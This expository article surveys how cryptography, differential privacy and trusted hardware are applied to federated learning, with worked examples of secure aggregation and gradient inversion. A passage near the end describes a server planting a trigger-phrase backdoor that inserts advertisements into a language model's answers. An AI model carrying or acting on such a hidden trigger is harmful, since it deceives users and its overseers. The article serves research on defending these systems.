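# Techniques borrowed from cryptography, federated learning, game theory and information theory to secure machine learning, and where they failed

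## Attackers, guarantees and the parts of a learning system

In machine learning, a program adjusts a model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. Some of the examples may be private, and some may come from strangers. Once the model is in use, anyone who can send it inputs can send hostile ones. To protect such systems, researchers borrowed encrypted computation from cryptography, calibrated noise from the study of statistical databases, fault tolerance from distributed computing, equilibria and payments from game theory, and leakage bounds and codes from information theory.

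Much of the appeal of the borrowed techniques was the prospect of proving a system secure. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that people adopt most defences because they appear to work. Most everyday encryption lacks such proofs too, since it is secure only against attackers with limited computing power. But a cryptographer can describe an attacker and prove that this attacker fails. The proof covers only attackers who fit the description, which is called the threat model and sets out who the attacker is, what they know and control, what they want and how often they may try.

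### One round of federated learning

Federated learning is probably the system that has borrowed most heavily from other fields. In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, contribute to one model, and a server coordinates them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for use on phones, which hold photos and typed messages that make good training data but that people are especially reluctant to upload.

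Training proceeds in rounds. The server holds the current parameters, w_t, and sends them to a random selection of clients. Client k, which holds n_k examples, computes a gradient g_k: a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the average error on its own examples would change if that parameter rose slightly. The client sends back g_k and keeps the examples. If every client takes part and they hold n examples between them, the server then computes

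w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ_k (n_k / n) g_k

where η is the size of the step. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. McMahan and colleagues call this version FedSGD. In their other version, FedAvg, each client takes several such steps alone and returns its new parameters, and the server averages those. The extra local work cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters when phones have slow connections.

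Federated learning was originally defined by keeping the raw data on the device, but the definition has since loosened. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), also at Google, propose a definition in *Federated Learning in Practice* based on clients' control over their data and over the computations that may use them. Their goal for the coming years would allow secured data in the cloud.

McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and will usually contain much less. That is true, but this limit doesn't rule out the server learning the whole dataset from an update. In one of their own examples, the model's inputs are simple word counts, and the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

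### Gradient inversion

For some neural networks, the server can recover the examples by division. A neuron in the first layer computes z = w·x + b from an input x, and outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. When z is positive, the gradient for the weights w is some number c times x, and the gradient for the bias b is c itself. If x = (3, 5) and c = 0.2, the client sends (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and the server divides the first by the second to get (3, 5).

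When a batch contains several examples, a neuron that more than one of them activates gives only a blend. In *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) first recover the examples that activate some neuron alone. They then subtract those examples' contributions from every other neuron's gradient, which leaves some of these neurons with a single example as well. They repeat the process until they can recover no more examples. A server that only watched an honestly trained network recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single round. The attack needs a fully connected first layer of the kind just described and one client's gradient, uncombined with those of other clients.

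Most image models do not begin with such a layer, so the attacker has to search for the image. The usual method, gradient matching, starts from random noise, computes the gradient that this fake image would produce, and adjusts the image until its gradient resembles the one the client sent. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this method under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one image per update and its label known. The attack recovered recognisable structure from only one of five modern architectures trained on ImageNet, a standard image collection. It recovered nothing from three object detectors when clients trained them in the normal way. Small design choices had a large effect. In one older network, whether the attack worked depended on the order of normalisation and convolution.

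These results conflict less than they appear to, because the attacks exploit different things. Valadi and colleagues also studied only images, and they left out servers that tamper with the model and attackers who have a generative model trained on similar data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists work that extends inversion to large batches, to leakage accumulated over many rounds and to language models. Together, the results suggest that some updates reveal the data while others reveal very little, and that keeping the data local does not determine how much an update reveals.

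The uncertainty has had practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. The standard cryptographic protection against this is secure aggregation, a protocol that gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

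### Attacks and attackers

Gradient inversion is one of several kinds of attack on machine learning. NIST classifies attacks by whether they damage a system's availability, the integrity of its outputs, or privacy. Four kinds of attack recur throughout the literature.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In one case, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs and a classifier misread them. Poisoning happens during training, when an attacker corrupts the training data or, in federated learning, the updates. The attacker may want the model to fail in general, or may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a chosen trigger. Inference about training data includes reconstruction, as in gradient inversion, and membership inference, which aims only to decide whether a given example was in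 the training set. Even this can cause harm if the training set consists of patients with one disease. Model theft means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early attempt at a common threat model for the field, distinguishes a white-box attacker, who has information about the model's internals or training data, from a black-box attacker, who can only probe the model from outside.

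Cryptographers classify attackers by how far they may depart from the protocol. A semi-honest adversary follows it but tries to learn from what it sees, while a malicious adversary may depart from it in any way. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, calls the semi-honest model very weak, because an adversary that merely picks its random numbers in a non-random way may break the protocol completely. Daly and colleagues give the best case for using the model anyway, which is that it fits an intruder who can store and analyse everything that reaches the server but cannot install new code there.

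Distributed computing researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through fault or malice. In practice it has the same freedom as a malicious adversary, but the traditional concern in distributed computing is whether the honest machines still reach a correct result. Game theorists assume a rational participant, who breaks the rules only when it benefits from doing so. This assumes less hostility than the malicious model does, and its accuracy depends on how well one estimates what the participant values.

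A Sybil is one of many false identities run by a single attacker. Any of the attackers above can use Sybils, which especially undermine guarantees that depend on how many parties are corrupt. For example, some classical protocols guarantee a correct result as long as fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt. If anyone can open an account, one person can open enough of them to make up a third of the parties, and the guarantee no longer holds.

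### What a cryptographic proof guarantees

Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn only its output. To make this guarantee precise, cryptographers imagine a trusted party, called the ideal functionality, that collects all the inputs, computes the function and gives each participant its result. A protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in the real exchange of messages than if the trusted party did the computation.

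In the definition for two semi-honest parties, the first has input x, the second has input y, and they are to receive f₁(x, y) and f₂(x, y) respectively. Lindell calls everything the first party sees during the protocol its view: its input, its random numbers and the messages it receives. The protocol is secure against that party if an efficient program, called the simulator, can use only x and f₁(x, y) to produce a fake view that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. If the function is itself random, the fake view must also fit the outputs. The same must hold for the second party. A party that could have produced such a view from its own input and output learns nothing further from the real one.

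The definition also has to allow for malicious parties replacing their real input with another, because even the trusted party cannot prevent this. It computes the function correctly on whatever input it receives.

So the guarantee covers the process but not what the output reveals. Suppose five committee members cast encrypted ballots, and a protocol adds them up and publishes only the total. If the total is five in favour, it reveals how everyone voted, even though the cryptography worked perfectly. The same can happen in public elections. *The Still Secret Ballot* (2023) finds that published results should reveal an individual's vote only where a reporting unit is unanimous.

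### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses the output. It applies to a randomised algorithm M that takes a dataset and releases something: a statistic, say, or a trained model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one unit of data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

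Adding, removing or changing one unit of data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. If ε is near zero, the output looks much the same whether or not your data was included.

Suppose each committee member publishes their true vote with probability 3/4 and the opposite vote with probability 1/4. A published "yes" is then three times as likely from a supporter as from an opponent. Since 3 is about e^1.1, the scheme satisfies the definition with ε ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. Nobody can be sure of any one member's vote, even when all five published votes agree, but the random flips also make the total less reliable.

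The size of ε matters more than the label "differentially private". Daly and colleagues report that Google has launched more than thirty language models for its phone keyboard with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Ignoring δ, an observer who starts out 50% confident that a person's data was used in training can become about 73% confident at the lowest ε and more than 99.999% confident at the highest. The bound at the highest ε therefore rules out almost nothing by itself, though the actual leakage may be far lower. The figures also assume that the server honestly adds the noise. The definition of differential privacy doesn't ensure this, which is left to cryptography or trusted hardware.

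### Five questions for a borrowed technique

When someone applies a technique to machine learning, its proof remains valid, but the assumptions behind the proof may no longer hold. Five questions cover most of the differences between those assumptions and the new setting, and the committee vote is enough to illustrate them.

The committee's protocol assumes that each member picks their own ballot. In some electronic voting systems, an attacker can copy another voter's encrypted ballot without reading it and cast the copy as their own. The ideal functionality rules this out because the attacker must submit ballots without seeing anyone else's, so a system that allows copying does not meet the full definition. Federated learning has a subtler version of this problem. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) notes that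 proofs for secure aggregation assume the attacker has no control over honest parties' inputs. But an honest client computes its update from parameters that the server sent, so a malicious server can shape the inputs while the secure aggregation protocol works exactly as proved. The paper's attacks work even against the ideal functionality.

The output itself can reveal the inputs. In the committee's case, a total of five or zero reveals every vote, while a total of three reveals rather little. A sum of model updates contains much more information than a total of votes, with perhaps millions of entries, and the server receives a new sum each round.

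Guarantees also depend on what counts as a small change. For the committee it is one changed ballot, and releasing the exact total fails differential privacy. With five votes in favour, the total is certain to be five; if one ballot changes, it is certain not to be five, so only δ = 1 satisfies the inequality. If one member holds three proxy votes, protecting a single ballot no longer protects that person. Training data raise the same problem, because one user may have typed thousands of sentences. For adversarial examples, a small change usually means a small distance between two images, but a sticker on a road sign may be a large change by that measure and still fool no human.

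The attacker's goal also changes. A proof of ballot secrecy covers attackers who want to learn how others voted, but not a voter who takes a bribe and votes accordingly, since that ballot is valid. Similarly, secure aggregation hides a poisoned update just as well as it hides an honest one.

An attacker's power also depends on what they already know and how often they may try. In a vote of five, a member who knows three of the other ballots can subtract them and their own from the total to learn the last. Repetition helps too. Suppose an attacker with extra accounts adds copies of the ballot of Alice, one of the five voters. With three copies, the total reveals her vote unless it is exactly four. With four copies, it always reveals her vote. *How Efficient are Replay Attacks against Vote Privacy?*, which applies this kind of analysis to real elections, finds that a modest number of replays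 can cause a significant loss of privacy. An attacker on a deployed model may be able to send thousands of queries, adjusting each to the last answer, and may have read the paper that describes the defence. NIST remarks that researchers on adversarial examples have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attacks then broke them.

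## Secure aggregation: adding up updates without seeing them

In FedSGD, the server uses the clients' gradients only to compute a weighted average, so it needs just two totals, the sum of the weighted gradients n_k g_k and the sum of the counts n_k. Secure aggregation gives the server these totals and hides the individual terms. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) designed the best-known protocol for it in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which drop their connections without warning, often send data over metered connections and can usually reach each other only through the server.

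### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the updates 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so that counting past 99 starts again at 0. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number that the server does not know: r₁₂ = 20, r₁₃ = 31 and r₂₃ = 44. Within each pair, the client with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

y₁ = 5 + 20 + 31 = 56

y₂ = 7 − 20 + 44 = 31

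y₃ = 9 − 31 − 44 = −66 ≡ 34

The server receives 56, 31 and 34, which add up to 121, or 21 modulo 100. This is the sum of the three updates, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

The three messages reveal nothing else. If the updates had been 1, 10 and 10, the masks 24, 31 and 45 would have produced exactly the same messages, and those masks were just as likely. The same holds for any other three updates that add up to 21. In general, client u with update x_u sends

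y_u = x_u + Σ_{v>u} r_{uv} − Σ_{v<u} r_{vu} (mod R)

where R is large enough that the true total never wraps around.

A real update may have millions of entries, and each entry needs its own mask. To avoid exchanging masks of that length, each pair of clients uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange to agree on a short random seed, which both expand into the same long mask with a pseudorandom generator. Client u picks a secret key a_u and publishes g^(a_u), computed in a group where nobody knows an efficient way to recover a_u. Clients u and v can then both compute g^(a_u a_v) and hash it into a seed, but the server cannot, because it has seen only the two public values. This hides the updates only from a server with limited computing power, whereas truly random masks would hide them from any server.

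### Clients that drop out

If client 3 disconnects before sending its message, the server holds 56 + 31 = 87. This total still includes the masks 31 and 44, which client 3's message would have cancelled, so the true sum of 12 stays hidden.

Bonawitz and colleagues prepare for this with Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any t of them are enough to rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing about it. To split the number 42 among three people so that any two can recover it, the secret's owner picks a random slope, say 17, and gives each person one height of the line 42 + 17x, taken at x = 1, 2 and 3. These heights are 59, 76 and 93. Any two points determine the line, whose height at x = 0 is the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible secret. The real scheme works modulo a large prime and uses a higher-degree polynomial when t is greater than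 two.

Each client splits its secret key in this way before the updates go out. When client 3 disappears, the other clients send their shares to the server, which rebuilds client 3's key, recomputes the two leftover masks and subtracts them to get 87 − 75 = 12.

But the server could lie about who dropped out, as *FederBoost* (2020) explains when describing the protocol. If the server receives client 3's message of 34 but claims it didn't, it obtains the masks 31 and 44 and computes 34 + 75 = 109 ≡ 9, which is client 3's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask, b, and splits that into shares too. With b₃ = 50, client 3 sends 84, and removing the pairwise masks leaves 59 instead of 9. For each client, the others reveal shares of the private mask if it stayed or of the secret key if it dropped out, but never both.

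The complete protocol takes five rounds:

1. Each client sends the server signed public keys, one for masking and one for encrypting messages to other clients. The server passes them on.
2. Each client splits its private mask's seed and its masking key into shares, and sends every other client an encrypted share of each through the server.
3. Each client sends its masked update.
4. The server announces whose updates arrived, and the remaining clients sign that list.
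5. Each client checks the signatures, then sends shares of the private masks of clients on the list and of the masking keys of those who dropped out. The server removes the remaining masks from the total.

The signatures matter because double masking works only if the server names the same dropouts to everyone, as *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out. Otherwise the server could collect shares of client 3's private mask from half the clients and shares of client 3's key from the rest. Suppose fewer than a third of the n clients collude with the server, and a list needs signatures from more than two thirds of all clients. Two contradictory lists would then need more than 4n/3 signatures in total. Honest clients sign only one list, so even if every colluding client signs both, there are fewer than 4n/3 signatures.

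Clients also register their signing keys in advance. Otherwise, the server could fill a round with Sybils whose updates it knows, and subtract those updates from the total. If the server is only semi-honest, the protocol can omit the signatures and the consistency check. The protocol becomes much simpler if the participants are large organisations that will not drop out midway, as *FederBoost* assumes.

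With 16-bit values, about a thousand clients and a million entries per update, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. With 16,000 clients and 16 million entries, the factor is 1.98. The work per client still grows in proportion to the number of clients. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) reduced that growth to a power of the logarithm of the number of clients. Flamingo, a 2023 protocol, reuses one setup over many training rounds and, according to *DisAgg* (2026), leaves the unmasking to a small committee of decryptors. With all these protocols, the server can no longer run robust averaging methods that inspect individual updates for signs of poisoning.

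### Different models for different clients

The protocol does not check that every client received the same parameters. Pasquini and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call model inconsistency. The server sends the real model to one target and sends everyone else a model altered so that their gradients are zero.

In the example, client 1 is the target and still sends 56. Clients 2 and 3 now have updates of zero, so they send −20 + 44 = 24 and −31 − 44 = −75 ≡ 25. The server adds 56, 24 and 25 to get 105, or 5 modulo 100, which is client 1's update. The result would be the same with a million other clients, as long as their updates were all zero.

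The server can easily force these zeros in networks built from the neurons described earlier, which output zero unless z = w·x + b is positive. If the server sets the weights w to zero and the bias b to zero or a negative number, z is never positive, whatever the client's data. Slightly changing w or b then doesn't affect the error, so their gradient is zero. In a simple network, the server only has to do this to the first layer, if no later bias is positive. The last layer's biases usually still have a nonzero gradient, but they are a tiny fraction of the parameters, and the server can ignore them or choose an architecture without them.

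Using FedAvg does not prevent the attack, because a client whose gradients are all zero returns the altered parameters Θ̃ unchanged. The server therefore receives (n − 1)Θ̃ plus the target's new parameters, and subtracts (n − 1)Θ̃, which it already knows.

The server ends up with one client's update, as it would without secure aggregation. Valadi and colleagues found that how much of the client's data the server can reconstruct depends on the model's architecture, but a malicious server can also send the client a model that makes reconstruction easier.

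Even the ideal functionality would not stop the attack, since it would receive 5, 0 and 0, add them correctly and report 5. The security proof still holds, because a simulator given only the number 5 could fake every message the server sees. But the sum reveals one user's update, because the server chose models that made the other two updates zero. Bonawitz et al. and Bell et al. both proved their protocols secure against malicious servers, but made no claim about a whole training system built on them.

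A client could easily notice that its entire gradient is zero and leave the round. If all the non-target clients did so, too few would remain for the server to unmask anything. Pasquini and colleagues designed a less conspicuous version, the canary-gradient attack, which tests only whether a particular image is in the target's batch. The server trains part of the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient if the image is present and none otherwise. It disables only those two parameters in everyone else's model, so their entries in the sum come from the target alone. In a small image network, the two parameters were about 0.0007% of the total. The attack always detected the image when it was present, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128, with occasional false alarms from similar-looking images. The server needed a collection of images of the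 same general type to train the detector.

At about the same time, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues published *Robbing the Fed* (2021), an attack in which every client can receive the same altered model. The server adds a fully connected layer at the front of the network, and each neuron in it responds when some property of the input, such as average brightness, exceeds a threshold. If exactly one example lies between two neighbouring thresholds, subtracting one neuron's gradient from the next isolates that example's contribution, and division recovers the example as in the last section. The server must know roughly how the property is distributed in the clients' data to space the thresholds well, and it must be able to change the architecture. Pasquini and colleagues, whose own attack requires neither this knowledge nor this ability, call the added layer unworkable for typical vision models.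 Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, add that common software rejects or ignores parameters for a layer missing from the client's own copy of the model. This protects a client only if the server does not also control that copy.

### Repairs and their gaps

One repair is for clients to compare the models they received by exchanging signed fingerprints through the server, which can add an extra round. Pasquini and colleagues propose a more efficient method, which computes each mask from both the shared seed and the model that the client received. Two clients with different models compute different masks, which no longer cancel. Suppose client 1 still uses 20 and 31, but clients 2 and 3, working from the altered model, compute 63 and 8 for the masks they share with client 1. The server gets 5 + (20 − 63) + (31 − 8) = −15 ≡ 85, and cannot tell how much of that is client 1's update.

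The repair relies on registered keys, as the original protocol does. It also assumes that all clients should have the same model, which is false in personalised training and in asynchronous training, where clients start from different versions. The server can still send one malicious model to every client, which is all the attack in *Robbing the Fed* requires. The canary attack also still partly works, because the server learns that some client in the round has the image, though not which one.

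*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) restricts which parts of the sum the server can read, without checking the models. The server can read an entry only if at least t honest clients contributed a non-zero value to it. The method builds on Flamingo by having each client add an extra mask wherever its update is non-zero and share that mask with the decryptors. The server reports which clients contributed to each entry, and the decryptors return the extra masks only for entries with enough contributors.

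In the same attack on client 1, with a threshold of two, client 1 adds an extra mask of 37 to its 5. The others have zeros and add no extra mask, so the server is left with 42. If the server truthfully reports one contributor, it gets no mask back because this is below the threshold. If it falsely adds client 2, the decryptors return the sum of both clients' extra masks, say 37 + 80 ≡ 17 (mod 100). Subtracting this from 42 gives 25, which doesn't reveal client 1's 5.

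The scheme stops reconstruction that depends on exact zeros, even if every client received the same malicious model. However, it reveals to the server and the decryptors where each client's update is non-zero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor threat, but in the word-count model of McMahan and colleagues, those positions identify the words the user typed. Property inference, including the canary attack, is out of scope. A variant that Pasquini and colleagues describe may also get around the threshold. It sends non-target clients a well-trained model, whose gradients are small, and the target an untrained one. The small non-zero values would count as contributions unless the clients rounded them to zero, and the target's update would still dominate the sum.

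A third approach is for clients to inspect the model before they train it. Garov and colleagues proposed checking whether one example's gradient in a layer is large compared with the combined size of the others, because the server could then single that example out. Wang and Li later found that this check misses *Robbing the Fed* because that attack captures many examples at once and no single one dominates. Garov and colleagues had also built an attack, SEER, to evade such checks. They trained the model's parameters together with a secret decoder, so the parameters contain no hand-made pattern for clients to spot, and the decoder can extract an image from a batch of 512.

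Wang and Li argue that such attacks cannot be both powerful and well hidden in realistic systems. SEER depends on batch normalisation, which computes statistics across the whole batch and which federated systems often avoid, and it works best when clients take only one local step. Wang and Li also propose a statistical test of the parameters that a client can run before training, and conclude that with suitable detection these attacks are no serious threat in practice. Their conclusion concerns data reconstruction, but an attacker who wants only a yes-or-no answer about one image can succeed with much smaller changes to the parameters. An attacker who knows the test can also train against it, much as Garov and colleagues did with the earlier check. Suimon and colleagues add that a client that receives only part of the model cannot inspect the rest.

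### What an honest sum reveals

A server that sends everyone the same untampered model and follows every step still learns the sum. Ngo, Östman and colleagues examine this semi-honest case in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2024). Their server has two candidates for one client's update, for example one trained with a certain record and one without it, and must decide from the sum which one the client submitted. The only noise is the other clients' updates. They found that this noise gives weak protection even in a single round, because the updates have so many entries.

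A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the two candidates differ by 1 in every entry, and the other clients' total varies with a standard deviation of 10. The server learns almost nothing from a single entry, because the difference is only a tenth of a standard deviation. But over d independent entries, the gap in standard deviations grows with √d. With 10,000 entries the candidates are 10 standard deviations apart, and the server would almost never guess wrong. Real entries are correlated, which weakens the effect. The server must also know both candidates and how the other updates typically vary, which is a lot to assume of a real attacker but reasonable for a worst-case guarantee. Under that assumption, other clients' updates cannot replace deliberately chosen noise.

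Comparing sums from different rounds can reveal a single client's update. If the total is 21 with all three clients and 12 when client 3 is absent, client 3's update was 9. Lam and colleagues extended this subtraction to many rounds in 2021. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Lam's method works only if the server knows which clients took part in each round and keeps sending the same model, and the clients keep using the same data. In large deployments most phones take part only once, so the method would not apply.

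*When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a server can do with a language model's summed gradients if it follows the protocol throughout training and then tampers with the finished model. The server altered the model to insert an advertisement whenever a question contained a trigger phrase. To do this without spoiling the model's other answers, it needed training text resembling the clients' private data. It used the summed gradients to work out which words the clients' text was likely to contain, then had another language model write questions and answers around them. The tampered models inserted the advertisement in 98–100% of answers to questions containing the trigger phrase.

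That success rate alone doesn't show leakage, because the server could edit the final model however it liked. In an earlier comparison on medical questions, training on generic invented text also had a 93% success rate, but the average quality score for ordinary answers fell from 7.69 to 4.67 out of 10. With text built from the summed gradients, quality on mental-health questions stayed about the same, at 8.61 compared with 8.44 for the untouched model. This suggests that the sums revealed what kind of text the clients had, though not necessarily any exact sentence. The test had only four clients in one setting and six in the other, and a sum over thousands of phones may reveal much less.

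### Adding noise inside the sum

Differential privacy can limit what the sum reveals by adding noise. In central differential privacy, the server adds the noise after computing the total, and the clients have to trust it to do so. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update even if the server sees that update alone. The clients don't have to trust the server, but the noise from all of them accumulates in the total.

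Distributed differential privacy combines local noise with secure aggregation. Suppose 10,000 clients send updates and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of the summed independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients, so each client can add noise of only 0.1. That is too little to protect a single update, but secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the total. Under local differential privacy, each client would have to add noise of 10, and the sum would have noise of 1,000. Each client must also scale down any update that exceeds a fixed size, since otherwise no fixed amount of noise would be enough. Because masks work on whole numbers, clients round their updates and draw the noise from a discrete distribution.

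The total noise reaches its planned level only if all clients add their shares. If a third of them collude with the server and add none, the noise's standard deviation falls to about 82% of the planned value, and the other clients must add more to make up for it.

Pasquini and colleagues point out that model inconsistency still works against this combination, because the server can make the noisy sum depend on the target alone and so knows whose data it is looking at. The differential privacy bound still holds whatever the other clients submit, including zeros, as long as they add their noise. But the target loses the additional, unproven protection of having its update mixed with others. That loss matters little when ε is small, but ε is often large because strong noise makes models less accurate, and then the mixing may have been most of the client's protection.

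### One message per client

Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol requires a phone to stay in contact over five rounds. In newer designs, most clients send a single message. In Willow, which Bell-Clark and colleagues introduced in 2024, each client encrypts its update and can then disconnect. The server combines the ciphertexts into an encryption of the sum, and a fixed committee jointly decrypts it. *DisAgg* counts two setup rounds and two decryption rounds for this committee, the last of which replaces the key shares of members who have dropped out. Separate verifiers audit the server, which might otherwise try to get the committee to decrypt a "sum" containing only one client's update. Other systems do the addition in trusted hardware.

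Willow moves both work and trust from the clients to the committee. A client's message does not grow with the size of the committee, but if enough members collude with the server, they can decrypt individual updates. *OPA* (2024) presents a competing protocol that needs no verifiers and in which committee members, too, send only one message per aggregation. It concedes Willow's advantage in message size but questions how Willow would extend from a single sum to the many rounds that training requires.

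In either design, a client still computes its one message from the model the server sent. Willow's clients share no pairwise masks that could be bound to the model, so stopping model inconsistency would require some other check that every client received the same parameters.

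## Trusted hardware and outside verification

Secure aggregation hides each client's update, but clients still cannot check what the server does, such as whether it sent everyone the same model or added the promised noise. Google's newer systems do the server's work in trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including software the owner controls, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed the architecture, which Google first used to gather statistics from phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports its use in training language models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard.

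### Checking a server from a phone

Remote attestation proves which program a TEE is running. As it starts up, the processor takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the first code it loads and signs that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. That code then fingerprints the next layer of software, and so on up to the application. The source code is public and always compiles to the same binary, so anyone can work out which code a fingerprint stands for.

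A phone cannot check every machine that will handle its data, because many of them start up only after the upload. It therefore checks one program, a key service running in its own group of TEEs, and leaves the later checks to that service:

1. The phone receives a public encryption key, the key service's attestation and an access policy. For model training, the policy contains the whole Python program that may use the data, and fingerprints of the software that will run it.
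2. The phone checks the attestation, and checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the policy.
3. It encrypts its data, ties them cryptographically to the policy and uploads them to ordinary storage.
4. When a TEE later requests the decryption key, the key service checks that TEE's attestation and releases the key only if its software matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model inside TEEs and releases the results its code allows, in this case a model trained with differential privacy.

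An independent non-profit runs the log, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Google therefore can't give one targeted phone a policy that outsiders never see.

The key service checks that a program is the one in the policy, but it can't check whether that program protects privacy. A logged program could release raw data, and somebody would have to read the program to notice. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature, though Google's production system did not require one when they revised their paper in March 2025. The phone's side is harder to verify because few phones have a TEE that could attest to the app performing the checks, and that app may be proprietary.

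Google can keep part of the server's program secret without weakening the formal guarantee. Differential privacy holds whatever each user's data look like, so Google can first run a secret function on the data, as long as it processes each user's data separately. A function that processed several users' data together could copy one person's data into everyone's output, and noise meant to hide one contribution would then be far too small.

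### Limits on repeated use

Differential privacy also requires a limit on how often a program may run. An analyst who could compute the same statistic 100 times with fresh noise and average the results would reduce the noise to a tenth. The key service therefore records what each program has released. It keeps these records in the same memory as the decryption keys, so an operator who restarts the service to wipe the records also destroys the keys.

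The system also limits how far back a training program can restart after a crash. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes during round 206. It can resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because repeating round 200 would release a second version of that round's model with different noise.

Even a setting that the program chooses from the data can reveal someone's contribution. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a system that adds up contributions by group. Before adding noise, the system must limit how many groups one upload can affect, and it sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of groups per upload. An operator who wants to know whether Alice's upload covers one group or two can add 82 invented uploads that cover one group and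 17 that cover two. In sorted order, the 83rd upload then covers one group if Alice's does and two if hers does, so the limit reveals which. Google's system instead estimates the limit with a differentially private method, using uploads that it then leaves out of the totals.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on whether it covers each user or each upload. Google's Recorder app sends some users' transcripts to a TEE, where a language model sorts them by topic. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes the published totals as having user-level ε = 1, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload. If ten of a person's transcripts enter the same total, the bound for that person is ε = 10.

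### Training data leave the phone

In the new Gboard system, phones upload encrypted training examples, and the server computes the gradients. This fits the looser definition of federated learning that Daly and colleagues proposed in 2024, but abandons the original idea of keeping raw data on the phone.

The change seems reasonable because gradients can reveal the data anyway, and distributed differential privacy works as planned only if enough clients add their share of the noise. In the new system, the program adds all the noise. An operator can still surround a target with Sybils, but the privacy bound holds even if every other upload is fake.

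But a failure now exposes more. As long as the keys exist, someone who defeats the encryption or the hardware can get the original text without gradient inversion. The keys have expiry dates, but TEEs have no trusted clock, so the key service relies on the time that the operator supplies. Cheu and colleagues note that if the clock ran slow, new keys would look expired and phones would stop uploading. But an operator could still slow the clock after the data have arrived, as Eichner and colleagues acknowledge.

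### The Gboard comparison

Gboard first used the architecture to find common words missing from its dictionaries (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). The previous method used local differential privacy, with ε = 10 per phone per day against a server that inspected the uploads. The new method has ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 per phone per week, the same ε as the committee vote with random flips. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

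For model training, the old system needed phones that were charging, on WiFi and able to finish computing a gradient. Over the 38 days it trained a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

Having the data in advance also reduces the noise required. The privacy loss depends on how many times training uses each phone's data and how far apart those uses are. For an English model, the new system had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 per round, so it could run about 1,800 rounds before reusing any upload. Over 5,000 rounds, it used each upload at most three times. In the old system, a phone might contribute up to eight times, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to reach the same privacy level after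 5,000 rounds.

Daly and colleagues then compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. They measured privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that uses a single number, ρ. A lower ρ means more privacy.

| | Previous production model | Best model trained in TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy budget ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.3 | 4.7 |
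| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Typing speed and corrections | baseline | no clear change |

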